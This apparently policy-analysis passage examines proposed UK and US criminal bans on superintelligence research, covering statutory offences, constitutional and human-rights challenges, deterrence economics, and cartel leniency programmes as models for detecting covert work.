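For the intentional offence in clause 7, the prosecutor only has to show that the defendant intentionally took part in activities "designed to" develop a superintelligence, or to improve a precursor skill such as hacking. Nobody needs to have built a superintelligence or come close. The best evidence would be project plans, requests for compute and the tests that managers used to judge progress. A covert team would presumably avoid writing down its purpose, but a large team would struggle to work without any record of what it was trying to build.

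Recklessness (defined in clause 8) is easier to prove because the court presumes a substantial risk once a precursor skill has materially improved. Under clause 13, an improvement is material if someone with relevant expertise would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's capacity. New general-purpose models tend to be better at programming, which also makes them better at attacking computers, so the presumption could apply to a large share of ordinary releases. The draft does not make clear whether a defendant can rebut the presumption.

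The case would then depend largely on whether a reasonable developer would have released the model. A laboratory would call witnesses from its competitors to testify that everyone releases such models. The prosecution could answer that a whole industry can be reckless. Skipping safety tests would be unlikely to protect a developer, because failing to give the risk due consideration may itself be reckless.

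The rule that a voluntary safety code is no defence applies only to the intentional offence. In a recklessness case, the court must consider precautions beyond the legal minimum, how foreseeable the risk was, and whether the developer ignored warnings or test results. But it must disregard extra precautions to the extent that they were meant to manage the dangers of a superintelligence rather than prevent its development. A company could get credit for removing hacking manuals from its training data, but not for constructing a secure building to house the finished system. The Illinois bill would give developers much more credit for voluntary effort. It would protect them from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they met conditions that include publishing a safety and security protocol.

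Clause 14 of the draft makes automating AI research a separate offence. Research counts as automated only if the AI system shapes the objectives or methods and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A company might therefore avoid the offence by having an employee approve every stage without reading much. For precursor skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it has no such rule for automated research. A judge might be reluctant to add one, since courts usually resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

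### Who in the company is guilty?

Many people contribute to a large training run, and some know little about its purpose. An engineer may repair the network between the chips without ever seeing the model, and the people who chose its goals may never have worked on the code.

Clause 22 is designed to catch both, because anyone who is partly responsible for another person's offence, or contributes to it, is also guilty. To have a defence, the accused must show that their purpose was innocent, that they could not reasonably have known, and that they took all reasonable steps. Someone who honestly believed the project was a translation tool, but should have asked more questions, would have no defence and could in principle face life imprisonment, like the person who planned the work.

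This departs sharply from the usual English rule. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that a person who helps with someone else's crime is guilty only if they intended to assist or encourage it. Requiring defendants to prove their innocence may also conflict with the presumption of innocence in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. *R v Lambert* (2001) concerned a drug offence that also carried a possible life sentence. Most of the judges in the House of Lords, then the highest court, thought that the defendant should only have to raise evidence for a defence, which the prosecution would have to disprove. A court might well read clause 22 the same way.

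Executives are a more natural target for prosecutors. Under the draft, a court deciding whether someone abroad controlled work in the United Kingdom may consider who approved the funding, allocated the compute, set the technical objectives and had the power to end the project. The same evidence would help show who was responsible in a purely domestic case.

Inspectors could also require explanations from staff, and refusing without a reasonable excuse would be an offence. The draft allows prosecutors to use information from inspections, but they might not be able to use these answers at trial. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights found a trial unfair because prosecutors had relied on statements that inspectors had compelled the defendant to make.

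Convicting the company is also a problem, because the draft has no rule for deciding what a company intended. English courts have traditionally required that someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind" had the intent, which is hard to prove in a large firm where executives delegate technical decisions. Parliament began to relax this test in 2023, starting with economic crimes. American federal courts go further and generally hold a company responsible for a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

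### Is the law too vague?

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a criminal law to give people fair warning of what it forbids and to limit the discretion of police and prosecutors. A law that sets a FLOP threshold easily meets this test, but one that relies on a definition based on capability may not.

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving a serious potential risk of injury. That part required judges to imagine a typical version of the crime and estimate its risk, without looking at what the defendant had done. But the Court said it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct.

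Both sides in an AI case could use that decision. The prosecution would point out that the American bill's phrase "could lead to" applies to an actual system with measurable abilities. The defence would answer that judges can assess the risk of driving too fast because there have been many crashes, whereas nobody has seen an AI system lead to superintelligence. The defence argument seems stronger where the charge depends on "could lead to" alone than where the system has a trait from the bill's list.

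Some defendants would struggle to argue that the law is too vague. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court confirmed that a person whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot challenge it for being unclear when applied to others. Scher and colleagues observe that many AI laboratories openly aim to build systems that surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. A company that advertises this goal could hardly claim that it did not know a ban on superintelligence covered its work.

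Congress could also leave the details to the new Department of Artificial Intelligence, which could replace vague phrases with test scores or compute limits. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, emphasise that an agency's authority must come from Congress. This matters more since the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* (2024) that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. If the department read "superintelligence" to cover a new kind of system, judges would decide for themselves whether Congress had meant that.

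### Does the First Amendment protect AI research?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech. How strictly a court applies it depends on what the law restricts. A law that regulates conduct and limits expression only incidentally faces intermediate scrutiny, which means it must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and must not burden much more speech than necessary. A law that targets speech because of its content usually faces strict scrutiny and fails unless it is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before it is published.

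A limit on training runs or chips mostly restricts conduct rather than speech. A laboratory could argue that it needs to compute in order to speak, much as a newspaper needs a press, but a limit based on the number of operations applies regardless of any message. It treats a model that writes essays the same as one that predicts the shapes of proteins. The Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether the First Amendment protects scientific experiments. A ban on publishing research methods would be much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

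The closest precedents come from disputes over encryption and copyright. In the 1990s, the US government required a licence to export encryption software, and it treated posting the source code online as export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, challenged the rules. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), two of three appeals judges held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas. They found the licensing scheme an unconstitutional prior restraint because it gave officials too much discretion and applicants no adequate route to a court. The appeals court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case, but the government then relaxed its rules and the larger panel never ruled.

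Peter Junger, a law professor, brought a similar case because he wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. The court indicated that intermediate scrutiny was the right test, since code also makes computers do things. The export rules had changed during the appeal, so the court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether they passed that test.

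*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows how a government can win even if code is speech. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The appeals court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order barring him from posting or linking to it. The judges reasoned that the law targeted what the program did, regardless of any idea it expressed. A program can act as soon as somebody clicks on it, unlike a recipe, which has no effect until a person understands it and decides to follow it.

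*Corley* was a civil case about a finished program, so the court did not decide whether Congress could imprison someone for explaining a method in plain English. The distinction between describing a method and writing a program has also become less clear since 2001, because AI systems can now turn a written description into working code. A prosecutor might argue that a detailed paper on a training method is almost as functional as software. If courts accepted that, they could extend *Corley* to a great deal of scientific writing.

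Model weights are harder to classify than source code because nobody can read a hundred billion numbers for their meaning. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. An essay in Lawfare, a legal publication, is titled *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Muffett's post of the same title dismisses that claim as "Poppycock". He predicted that people would soon print weights on T-shirts, as activists did with encryption code in the 1990s. At 4,000 numbers per shirt, a model with 100 billion weights would need 25 million shirts, which gives some support to the view that weights are different from code. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) examines whether weights are functional or expressive.

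Others would extend First Amendment protection to much more of AI development. Lawfare has also published an argument that rules aimed at large language models deserve strict scrutiny. In a review of state bills, FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, says the First Amendment applies to AI much as it applied to the printing press and the camera. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) relies on the public's right to receive information and on a developer's right to editorial control. He argues that companies make expressive choices when they select training data, set alignment objectives and shape guardrails. If courts agreed, an American law that required developers to filter their training data, as ControlAI's draft does, would regulate expression as well as safety.

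Barthold draws on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court recognised that social media companies express themselves by choosing which posts to show. That reasoning fits a company that instructs its model to avoid certain opinions much better than one that trains a larger model. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether decisions a company leaves to an AI system are the company's own expression. The editorial argument is therefore a serious obstacle to rules about what a model may say, but a weak one to a limit on compute.

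Even mild regulation may be challenged in court. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, and they describe California as an early test case.

### Can the government make an idea secret?

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act already restricts information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that somebody is a private person who has never seen a government document. This information is often called "born secret". It stays restricted until the government declassifies it, and passing it on can be a serious crime if the person intends or has reason to believe that it will harm the United States or help a foreign nation.

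The main test of the rule came in 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had relied on public sources and interviews. In *United States v. The Progressive*, a federal trial judge, Robert Warren, temporarily blocked publication. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, though he accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide. He also rejected the magazine's claim that the Act was too vague to apply to the article.

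His reasoning is useful to supporters of a ban on AI research, who also fear that published ideas will help others build something dangerous sooner. But the ruling is a weak precedent, because no appeals court decided whether the government may suppress an idea that a private person worked out from public material. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. The magazine printed the article later that year.

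A similar rule for AI would affect far more people. Governments dominated nuclear weapons research from the start, but private companies and universities do most AI research, and the mathematics behind it is also useful in medicine and weather forecasting. A judge might find it harder to see an immediate danger in one paper about training methods than in the design of a hydrogen bomb.

Mark and Scher describe the classification of AI research as a "classic prior restraint", and see the Atomic Energy Act as an administrative precedent for it. They also regard agency limits on the open release of models as a prior restraint. In the abstract of *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, they nevertheless maintain that the First Amendment does not rule out regulation. Scher wants a ban, so his admission that classification would be a prior restraint carries some weight. The Machine Intelligence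 Research Institute, which published the work, cautions that the topic is outside its team's expertise and calls the analysis a starting point.

Congress could avoid a prior restraint by punishing authors after publication instead of requiring approval beforehand. The law would still target speech for its content, but courts sometimes uphold such laws. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court upheld a criminal ban on giving terrorist groups training and expert advice, even for peaceful purposes, and gave considerable weight to the government's judgement about national security. The ruling covered only speech directed to or coordinated with foreign groups that the government had designated as terrorist organizations, so a ban on publishing papers to the general public would be harder to defend.

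### What would European courts ask?

European human rights law lets governments restrict expression more readily than American law does. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the United Kingdom, protects the freedom to receive and share information. A government may limit that freedom if the restriction has a clear basis in law, serves a listed purpose such as national security or public safety, and is necessary in a democratic society. Necessity includes proportionality, so a court weighs the harm to the individual against the benefit to the public. Article 7 requires criminal laws to be clear enough that people can foresee, with legal advice if necessary, what will make them liable.

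The European Court of Human Rights treats academic freedom as part of freedom of expression. In *Sorguç v. Turkey* (2009), it sided with a lecturer whom the Turkish courts had ordered to pay damages for criticising how his university appointed staff. Such cases strongly protect what academics write and say, but offer much less help to someone who claims a right to run a large experiment.

ControlAI's draft mentions Article 10 only once, in its definition of manipulation by AI, and has no exemption for academic publication. To help show that precautions are proportionate, it requires the Home Secretary to tell Parliament, before prescribing any, which dangers they address and why they restrict no more than those dangers require. The Home Secretary must review this assessment at least every six months. The outright ban on automated AI research has no comparable safeguard. The government would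 have to persuade a court that prison was a proportionate response to research that had not yet harmed anyone.

Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights separately protects scientific research and academic freedom. Any limits must be proportionate and leave the essence of the right intact. Germany's constitution guarantees freedom of research without listing any grounds for restricting it, but the German Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetic engineering in 2010 because other constitutional interests, such as health and the environment, can justify limits. It held that the legislature had a special duty of care while scientists were still unsure about the long-term effects. A government defending an AI ban would rely heavily on that reasoning. However, the disputed rules mainly concerned a public register and compensation for neighbouring farmers, so imprisoning people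 for doing research would need a much stronger justification.

In the United Kingdom, a defendant who won the human rights argument might still go to prison. Judges must interpret legislation compatibly with the European Convention on Human Rights where they can, but they cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. They can declare it incompatible, but it stays in force until Parliament or ministers change it. The defendant could take the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which often takes years to decide.

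## What deters people from a crime that is rarely detected?

Even a law that survives every court challenge achieves little if the police seldom learn of the offence. Covert AI research has no obvious victim to report it, and the people involved have good reason to keep quiet. The American and British proposals both threaten very heavy sentences. Most of the evidence about real offenders does not support the idea that severe sentences can make up for a low chance of punishment, although economic theory gives it some support.

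### Becker's model of crime

Deterrence means preventing an offence by threatening punishment. The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974), treated crime as a choice like any other. A person compares what he expects from the crime with what he could get by spending the same time on something legal. Let *Y* be the gain from the crime, *p* the probability of conviction, and *f* the cost of the punishment to the offender, expressed in money. His expected utility from the crime is *p*U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)U(*Y*), where U measures how much he values a given sum. He offends if this exceeds the utility of his best alternative.

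Someone who is indifferent to risk offends if the extra gain from the crime exceeds the expected penalty, *p* times *f*. A 50% chance of one year in prison deters him as much as a 5% chance of ten years, because the expected sentence is half a year in both cases.

Since police and courts are expensive, Becker's model implies that a government facing offenders who are indifferent to risk should let the probability of conviction fall almost to zero and raise the punishment to match. The argument is stronger if offenders dislike risk. But Becker thought real offenders responded more to a change in probability than to an equal percentage change in punishment. In his model this means they like risk, so rare but severe punishments are no longer the best policy.

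A low chance of prison does not by itself set AI research apart from ordinary crime. In Becker's figures for the United States in 1960, only about 2.4% of burglaries led to someone entering prison, and burglars in state prisons served about two years. The expected penalty for one burglary was therefore about 18 days. (Becker warned that such estimates contain large errors, and this one leaves out many juveniles.)

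Burglars usually offend more than once, and the risk accumulates. If the chance of detection is *p* for each offence, the chance of at least one detection in *n* offences is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, a formula George Stigler gives in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970, reprinted in 1974). If each burglary carries a 2.4% chance of prison, someone who commits fifty has a 70% chance of going to prison at least once. A covert AI project is a single offence, but it may last for years, and the authorities have another chance to find it each year.

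### Why long sentences lose their force

In the model, a twenty-year sentence counts as twice as bad as a ten-year sentence, but most people give less weight to years that are further away. To someone who discounts the future at 10% a year, ten years in prison weigh as much as 6.1 undiscounted years, twenty years as much as 8.5, and forty years as much as 9.8. Doubling the sentence from twenty years to forty therefore adds only 15% to the threat, whereas doubling the probability of conviction doubles it. A delay before the sentence starts weakens the threat further. If the trial of a large AI company took five years, a twenty-year sentence would weigh only as much as 5.3 undiscounted years when the person was deciding whether to commit the crime.

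Offenders also have to guess their chance of being caught. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) describes an argument that people tend to overestimate rare events, so even a small increase in a very low perceived risk could change behaviour a great deal. If so, a few well-publicised convictions might help a ban on AI research by frightening many people. But the National Institute of Justice, the US Department of Justice's research agency, concludes that even draconian punishment does not effectively deter criminals who see only a slim chance of getting caught. Nobody seems to have measured how AI researchers would judge the risk.

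Fines also have a limited effect on companies, because a company can lose only what it owns. A start-up with $20 million in assets has no more to fear from a $2 billion fine than from a $20 million one, because either would bankrupt it. Its investors would lose their stakes but would not usually have to pay the rest of the fine. A covert group could keep its assets small by renting chips and distributing cash to its founders.

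Finally, a heavier penalty can reduce the chance of conviction. Becker acknowledged that judges and juries may refuse to convict if punishments are very high, and James Andreoni developed the idea in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (1991). Jurors who worry about punishing an innocent person will want stronger evidence when the punishment is worse. Suppose a legislature raises a sentence from five years to twenty, and the chance of conviction at trial falls from 60% to 15%. The expected penalty stays at three years.

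English juries in the eighteenth century often valued stolen goods just below the amount that carried the death penalty. A modern jury might be similarly reluctant to expose a junior engineer to a harsh penalty if the engineer had not realised what the project was for. Jurors would probably have much less sympathy for an executive who had planned to build a superintelligence in secret.

### What the research on certainty and severity found

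Criminologists call the probability of punishment its certainty and the size of the punishment its severity. Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence*, found consistent evidence that changes in police presence deter crime, but at most a modest effect from lengthening sentences that are already long. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), reviewing the economic literature in *Criminal Deterrence*, found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to attractive lawful work, but far less evidence that it responds to severity.

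Nagin's later chapter, also called *Deterrence*, discusses five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing:

- A randomised trial of ways to collect unpaid court fines found that the threat of imminent jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive to pay.
- California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a similar group who had been tried for a second serious crime but convicted of a lesser one.
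- Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect.
- In Florida, offending barely changed when young people turned 18 and became liable to much harsher adult punishment.
- A national survey found that young men thought jail for car theft was about five percentage points more likely once they reached adulthood, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed less crime.

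The results suggest that the first months of a threatened sentence account for most of its deterrent effect. The California law deterred some people, but Nagin notes that its costs probably far exceeded its benefits.

Some evidence suggests that harsher sentences also deter crime. In 2006 Italy released thousands of prisoners early, on condition that anyone who reoffended would serve the rest of the old sentence as well as the new one. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that reviewed a study of the release, reports that a 10% longer prospective sentence was associated with 7.4% fewer convictions. But the prisoners with less time left on their old sentences had also spent more time in overcrowded jails, which may have made them more likely to reoffend. This effect is hard to separate from deterrence in the data.

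The evidence on police is stronger. In a study of American cities from 1960 to 2010, Chalfin and McCrary estimated that 10% more police would reduce crime, weighted by its cost to victims, by about 5%. Durlauf and Nagin tentatively conclude that a government could probably reduce crime without spending more if it shortened sentences and used the savings to pay for extra police.

Scher cites Nagin's 2013 work when he predicts that most people would obey a ban, but much of the evidence concerns street crime and visible patrols. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly as sentinels, by being present before it happens, and doubts that better investigation afterwards does much to raise the risk of arrest. When German forces arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robberies rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Secret AI research is more like fraud than robbery because patrols can't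 observe it, so the authorities would need some other way to make detection seem likely.

AI researchers also differ from the people in these studies. An 18-year-old car thief may act on impulse, while a researcher who joins a covert project plans for months and has a career to lose. Nagin points out that the informal consequences of arrest, such as losing friends and standing, can be far worse than the legal penalty. Researchers should therefore be easier to deter than burglars who face the same risk of being caught, but this is an inference from their circumstances that nobody has tested.

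The certainty of punishment is the product of the chances of being discovered, charged and convicted. If the authorities discovered 20% of covert projects, charged half of the researchers they found, and convicted half of those charged, a researcher would have a 5% risk of conviction. Doubling any of the three rates would double that risk. But Nagin stresses that nearly all the evidence that certainty deters crime concerns the chance of getting caught, not the chance of being punished afterwards.

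Whether researchers can find legal work matters too. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran, but those with Western research grants were significantly less likely to say so. Survey answers are weaker evidence than behavior, but these suggest that a government could make a ban on AI research more effective by funding permitted work for people who lose their jobs because of the ban.

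### A tax experiment and a probation trial

The most useful evidence on hidden offences may come from tax. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Henrik Kleven and colleagues worked with the Danish tax authority on a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The following year it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, telling some that it would certainly audit their next return and others that the chance was 50%.

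The audits showed that cheating depended heavily on who reported the income. Danish employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the tax authority, and people under-reported this income by well under 1%. When only the taxpayer reported the income, auditors found that people had concealed about two-fifths of it. The true figure was presumably higher, since auditors miss some cash. Earlier audits and threatening letters led people to declare more of this self-reported income, and letters saying an audit was certain had more effect than the other letters. Neither audits nor letters changed how much people declared of the income that employers and banks reported, because they were already declaring almost all of it.

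The same Danes, facing the same law and penalties, were honest about one kind of income and much less honest about the other. For an AI ban, the closest equivalent to an employer's report is a record kept by whoever supplies the chips. ControlAI's draft would require designated suppliers to report regularly to the government their total capacity and the share that went to each large customer. Suppliers that failed to do so would face only a civil penalty. The comparison is also limited because Danish employers pay wages every month, while a laboratory needs to buy its chips only once and may already have them when the law takes effect.

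The second test was of swift and certain punishment. In 2004 a Honolulu judge, Steven Alm, started a programme called HOPE for people on probation, many of whom used drugs. Under ordinary probation, officers often overlooked repeated violations until a judge sent the person to prison for years. In HOPE, probationers took frequent random drug tests, and every violation quickly led to a few days in jail.

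Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman evaluated the HOPE programme in a randomised trial of 493 probationers, reported in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (2009). After a year, the police had arrested 21% of the HOPE group for new crimes, compared with 47% of the control group. The HOPE group failed 13% of its drug tests, compared with 46% for the control group, and spent about half as many days in prison.

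Pamela Lattimore and colleagues then tested the approach on more than 1,500 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. In *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (2016), they reported that police rearrested about 40% of the HOPE group and 44% of those on ordinary probation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Supporters of HOPE have attributed the weaker result to differences between the places and to the absence of Alm's personal influence on his probationers. If they are right, a government could not count on repeating the Hawaiian result elsewhere.

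The failed replication fits Nagin's caution about what happens after an arrest. Both groups were already under supervision, and the programme mainly changed how reliably judges punished violations that officers had found. With secret AI research, the main difficulty is finding the violation. Punishment would also be hard to make fast and consistent, because the offence would require expert witnesses and a long trial.

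### Why people obey when nobody is watching

Many people obey laws that they could safely break. The psychologist Tom Tyler (2024) accepts that the threat of punishment often works, and says that its likelihood matters most, then its speed, then its severity. But he is best known for explaining obedience by legitimacy, the belief that the authorities have a right to be obeyed. *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) reports interviews with 1,575 residents of Chicago, about half of whom his team interviewed again a year later. Those who thought the police and courts were legitimate were more likely to say that they kept the law. Their views on legitimacy depended largely on whether they thought the authorities treated people fairly.

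The study covered everyday offences such as speeding and shoplifting, and relied on self-reports. In *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017), Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep accept that people who feel fairly treated tend to be more law-abiding, but find little evidence that fair treatment makes them so. People who respect the law for other reasons may think better of the police.

If Tyler is right, the scope of an AI ban affects how many people obey it. Most researchers might accept that nobody should build a machine able to overthrow a government. They would find it much harder to respect a law that criminalized ordinary work on today's models, as Reason's Del Schlangen says the American bill would. A law that few researchers respect would have to rely mostly on fear of punishment, which works poorly when detection is rare.

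Professional norms could strengthen or weaken a ban. A doctor who ignores medical ethics may lose her licence, and colleagues who would never call the police may still refuse to work with her. AI researchers need no licence, and many regard open publication as a duty. But frontier research requires a team, and a taboo that deterred most skilled people would make a covert team hard to assemble. Each additional recruit might also report the project, particularly if the law rewards whistleblowers or spares the first member to confess.

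### When the penalties leave no reason to stop

Severe penalties can also leave people who have already broken the law with little reason to avoid a worse offence. Stigler observed that if a thief loses his hand for stealing $5, he may as well steal $5,000. Economists use the term marginal deterrence for the effect of punishing worse offences more heavily than lesser ones. Stigler wanted the expected penalty to rise with the gain, so that an offender never profits by doing something worse.

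ControlAI's draft does badly on this test. Clause 18 applies the same penalties to automated AI research as to building a superintelligence. Someone who had automated a laboratory's research would already face a maximum sentence of life, and the maximum would be no higher if they used that research to build a superintelligence, or later switched it on.

But a judge need not impose the maximum, and could give three years for the first of these and life for the last. The draft's list of sentencing factors does not mention how far the work had got, though English judges must already consider the harm an offence caused or risked. The draft also treats each further day of work as a new offence, so a company can limit its daily fines by stopping. A higher chance of detection for larger offences can also create marginal deterrence. Stigler expected the state to pursue larger offences more tenaciously,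 and a project close to superintelligence would probably use more chips and employ more people, which would make it easier to find.

Harsh penalties for the early steps can be justified, because a court could do nothing useful after a superintelligence had escaped control. But they also give people who have taken the first step less reason to turn back. A lower maximum for precursor work, or a guaranteed reduction for those who stop voluntarily, would give them more reason to stop. The American bill, from Sanders and Casar, has the same problem because it sets the same maximum penalties for breaking the temporary pause and the permanent ban. Those penalties include the loss of a company's charter, so a company that could already lose its charter for breaking the pause has less reason to avoid breaking the ban.

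Because hiding the crime carries a lower penalty than the crime itself, an offender may gain by destroying evidence. Under the British draft, destroying records that the government has ordered a company to keep carries at most two years in prison. Suppose an engineer expects a ten-year sentence if convicted of the research, and the training logs give prosecutors a 50% chance of convicting him. His expected sentence is five years. If deleting the logs cuts that chance to 20%, his expected sentence for the research falls to two years. Even if he were certain to get another two years for the deletion, the total would be four. Prosecutors could charge him with the older offence of perverting the course of justice, which has a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, but they would have to prove that he intended to obstruct justice.

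Stigler adds that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it narrows the difference in the risk of punishment between obeying the law and breaking it. If a covert developer had a 5% risk of conviction and a law-abiding one had a 2% risk, obeying the law would reduce the risk by only three percentage points. Broad presumptions of recklessness make convictions easier, but they may also make a ban a weaker deterrent if they lead to the conviction of innocent developers.

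### A company and a researcher

A hypothetical company with a turnover of $50 billion expects to gain $20 billion from forbidden research. The British draft would allow a fine of up to 10% of turnover, which is $5 billion. Even if the company were certain to pay it, the research would bring in $15 billion after the fine. If the chance of detection were 25%, the fine would have to exceed $80 billion, more than the company's annual turnover, to make the research unprofitable on average.

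Daily fines would not change the result quickly. At 5% of average daily turnover, they would total about $6.8 million a day, or $2.5 billion a year, so the company could continue for six years before the combined fines reached $20 billion. Taking away the company's gains would do more. The draft requires forfeiture of the model, which would prevent future profits, and a separate British law of 2002 lets courts confiscate what offenders have already made from crime.

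Dissolution, the American bill's penalty for companies, could cost the owners everything the company is worth. If they lost shares worth $300 billion, a 7% risk of detection would outweigh the gain. If they recovered half of that by selling the buildings, chips and lawful products, the risk would need to be more than 13%.

| Penalty for the company | Loss if detected | Chance of detection that outweighs a $20 billion gain |
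|---|---|---|
| Fine of 10% of turnover | $5 billion | None is high enough |
| The same fine plus a year of daily fines | $7.5 billion | None is high enough |
| Fine of 10% plus confiscation of the gain | $25 billion | Over 80% |
| Dissolution, half the value recovered | $150 billion | Over 13% |
| Dissolution, nothing recovered | $300 billion | Over 6.7% |

The threat of dissolution deters this company because it has a valuable lawful business to lose. It would do little to deter a start-up founded to break the law. Dissolution would also punish employees and shareholders who knew nothing of the research, so a government might hesitate to use it.

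Prison changes the decision because the executives who approve the research would serve the sentence themselves. Suppose the chief executive would personally gain $100 million and faces a 25% chance of ten years in prison. Her expected penalty is two and a half years, so the crime is worth it to her only if she values a year of freedom at less than $40 million. The company could offer her more money, but a rich person has little use for it in prison. If the risk of conviction were 5%, that threshold would be $200 million a year, and a purely calculating executive might well go ahead.

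Suppose a covert project offers a researcher $2 million more than she could earn legally over five years. She values a year of freedom at $1 million, and the sentence is 20 years. If the risk of conviction over the whole project is 5%, the expected penalty is one year, or $1 million, which is less than the extra pay, so she accepts. If she discounts future years in prison at 10% a year, the expected penalty falls to about $430,000. Raising the sentence to 40 years would then add only about $60,000, while doubling the risk of conviction would add $430,000, which would still not be enough to deter her.

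If the 5% risk applies to each year instead of the whole project, it grows to about 23% over five years, and the discounted expected penalty is about $1.9 million. If a conviction would also cost her $3 million in later earnings, the total rises to about $2.6 million and she refuses the job. A law that gave investigators a real chance of finding the project every year would deter her, even without a longer sentence.

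It would not deter everyone. A founder who expected shares worth $100 million would accept the same risk, and so might a researcher who believed her work would cure diseases and save millions of lives. She may care little about money and might see prison as an acceptable sacrifice. The authorities would have to stop such people by finding them or by denying them chips and colleagues.

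## How do cartel, fraud and doping rules deal with hidden violations?

Companies that fix prices, managers who falsify accounts and athletes who take banned drugs all act in secret, and the people they cheat rarely know enough to complain. Inspections and tests miss most of these offences, so enforcement has come to depend heavily on insiders who are willing to talk.

### How leniency turns a cartel against itself

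A cartel is a group of competing companies that secretly agree to keep prices high or divide up customers. Buyers pay too much, but they usually cannot tell whether a high price comes from a cartel or from ordinary price rises. In the United States, individuals who fix prices face up to ten years in prison. A company faces a fine of up to $100 million or twice the gain or loss from the offence, whichever is greater.

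A leniency programme spares or reduces punishment for the first participant who reports a joint offence. The US Department of Justice had offered leniency to companies since 1978, but few applied, partly because officials could refuse it. In 1993 the department made leniency automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation began, allowed companies to qualify even after an investigation had started, and protected employees who cooperated. It added a separate policy for individuals in 1994, as Spagnolo describes in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*.

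Suppose two companies run a cartel that will earn each of them another $30 million. Each would pay a $100 million fine if caught, and investigators have a 10% chance of finding the cartel on their own. Without leniency for confessing, each company would gain $20 million on average by staying silent but pay $100 million if it confessed, so neither confesses.

Now suppose the first company to confess goes free. A company that confesses while its partner stays silent pays nothing, but gives up the cartel's profits. If both decide to confess, each has an even chance of being first, so the average cost to each is $50 million. A company that stays silent while its partner confesses pays the full $100 million. Silence is now the better choice only if the chance that the partner will confess is below about 29%. Each company knows the other is making the same calculation, so a small doubt about the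 partner's silence can grow quickly.

Investigators can increase that doubt. If a raid on a related industry raised the chance of detection from 10% to 25%, a company would do better to stay silent only if the chance of its partner confessing was below about 9%. If the chance of detection rose above 30%, the company would do better to confess even if its partner was certain to stay silent. Leniency therefore makes ordinary detective work more effective but cannot replace it, because companies that never expect to be caught have little reason to doubt one another.

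Companies in a cartel also have reason to doubt their own employees. A sales manager who attended the cartel's meetings can apply for leniency on her own, and her company may then be too late to get it.

Leniency may also preserve evidence. In an economic model, Agisilaou (2013) found that companies are more inclined to keep incriminating records when a leniency programme exists, and more likely to destroy them when the cartel's profits are large compared with the fine. Similarly, the engineer in the earlier example, who gained by deleting training logs, might keep them if they could help him avoid prison.

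### Did leniency reduce the number of cartels?

Applications for leniency rose more than tenfold after 1993. Scott Hammond, a senior official in the department, claimed in 2001 that over five years the programme had uncovered more violations than search warrants, secret recordings and cooperating informants combined. But a rise in discoveries could mean either that the authorities are catching a larger share of cartels or that there are more cartels to catch.

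In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), Miller separated the two explanations with a model of how cartels form, collapse and get caught. If leniency improves detection, discoveries should jump at first, as the authorities catch existing cartels. If leniency also deters new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because there are fewer cartels to find. Miller checked every cartel case the department brought from 1985 to 2005 and found the expected rise and fall. His estimates imply that the detection rate rose by about 62% and the rate at which new cartels formed fell by about 59%.

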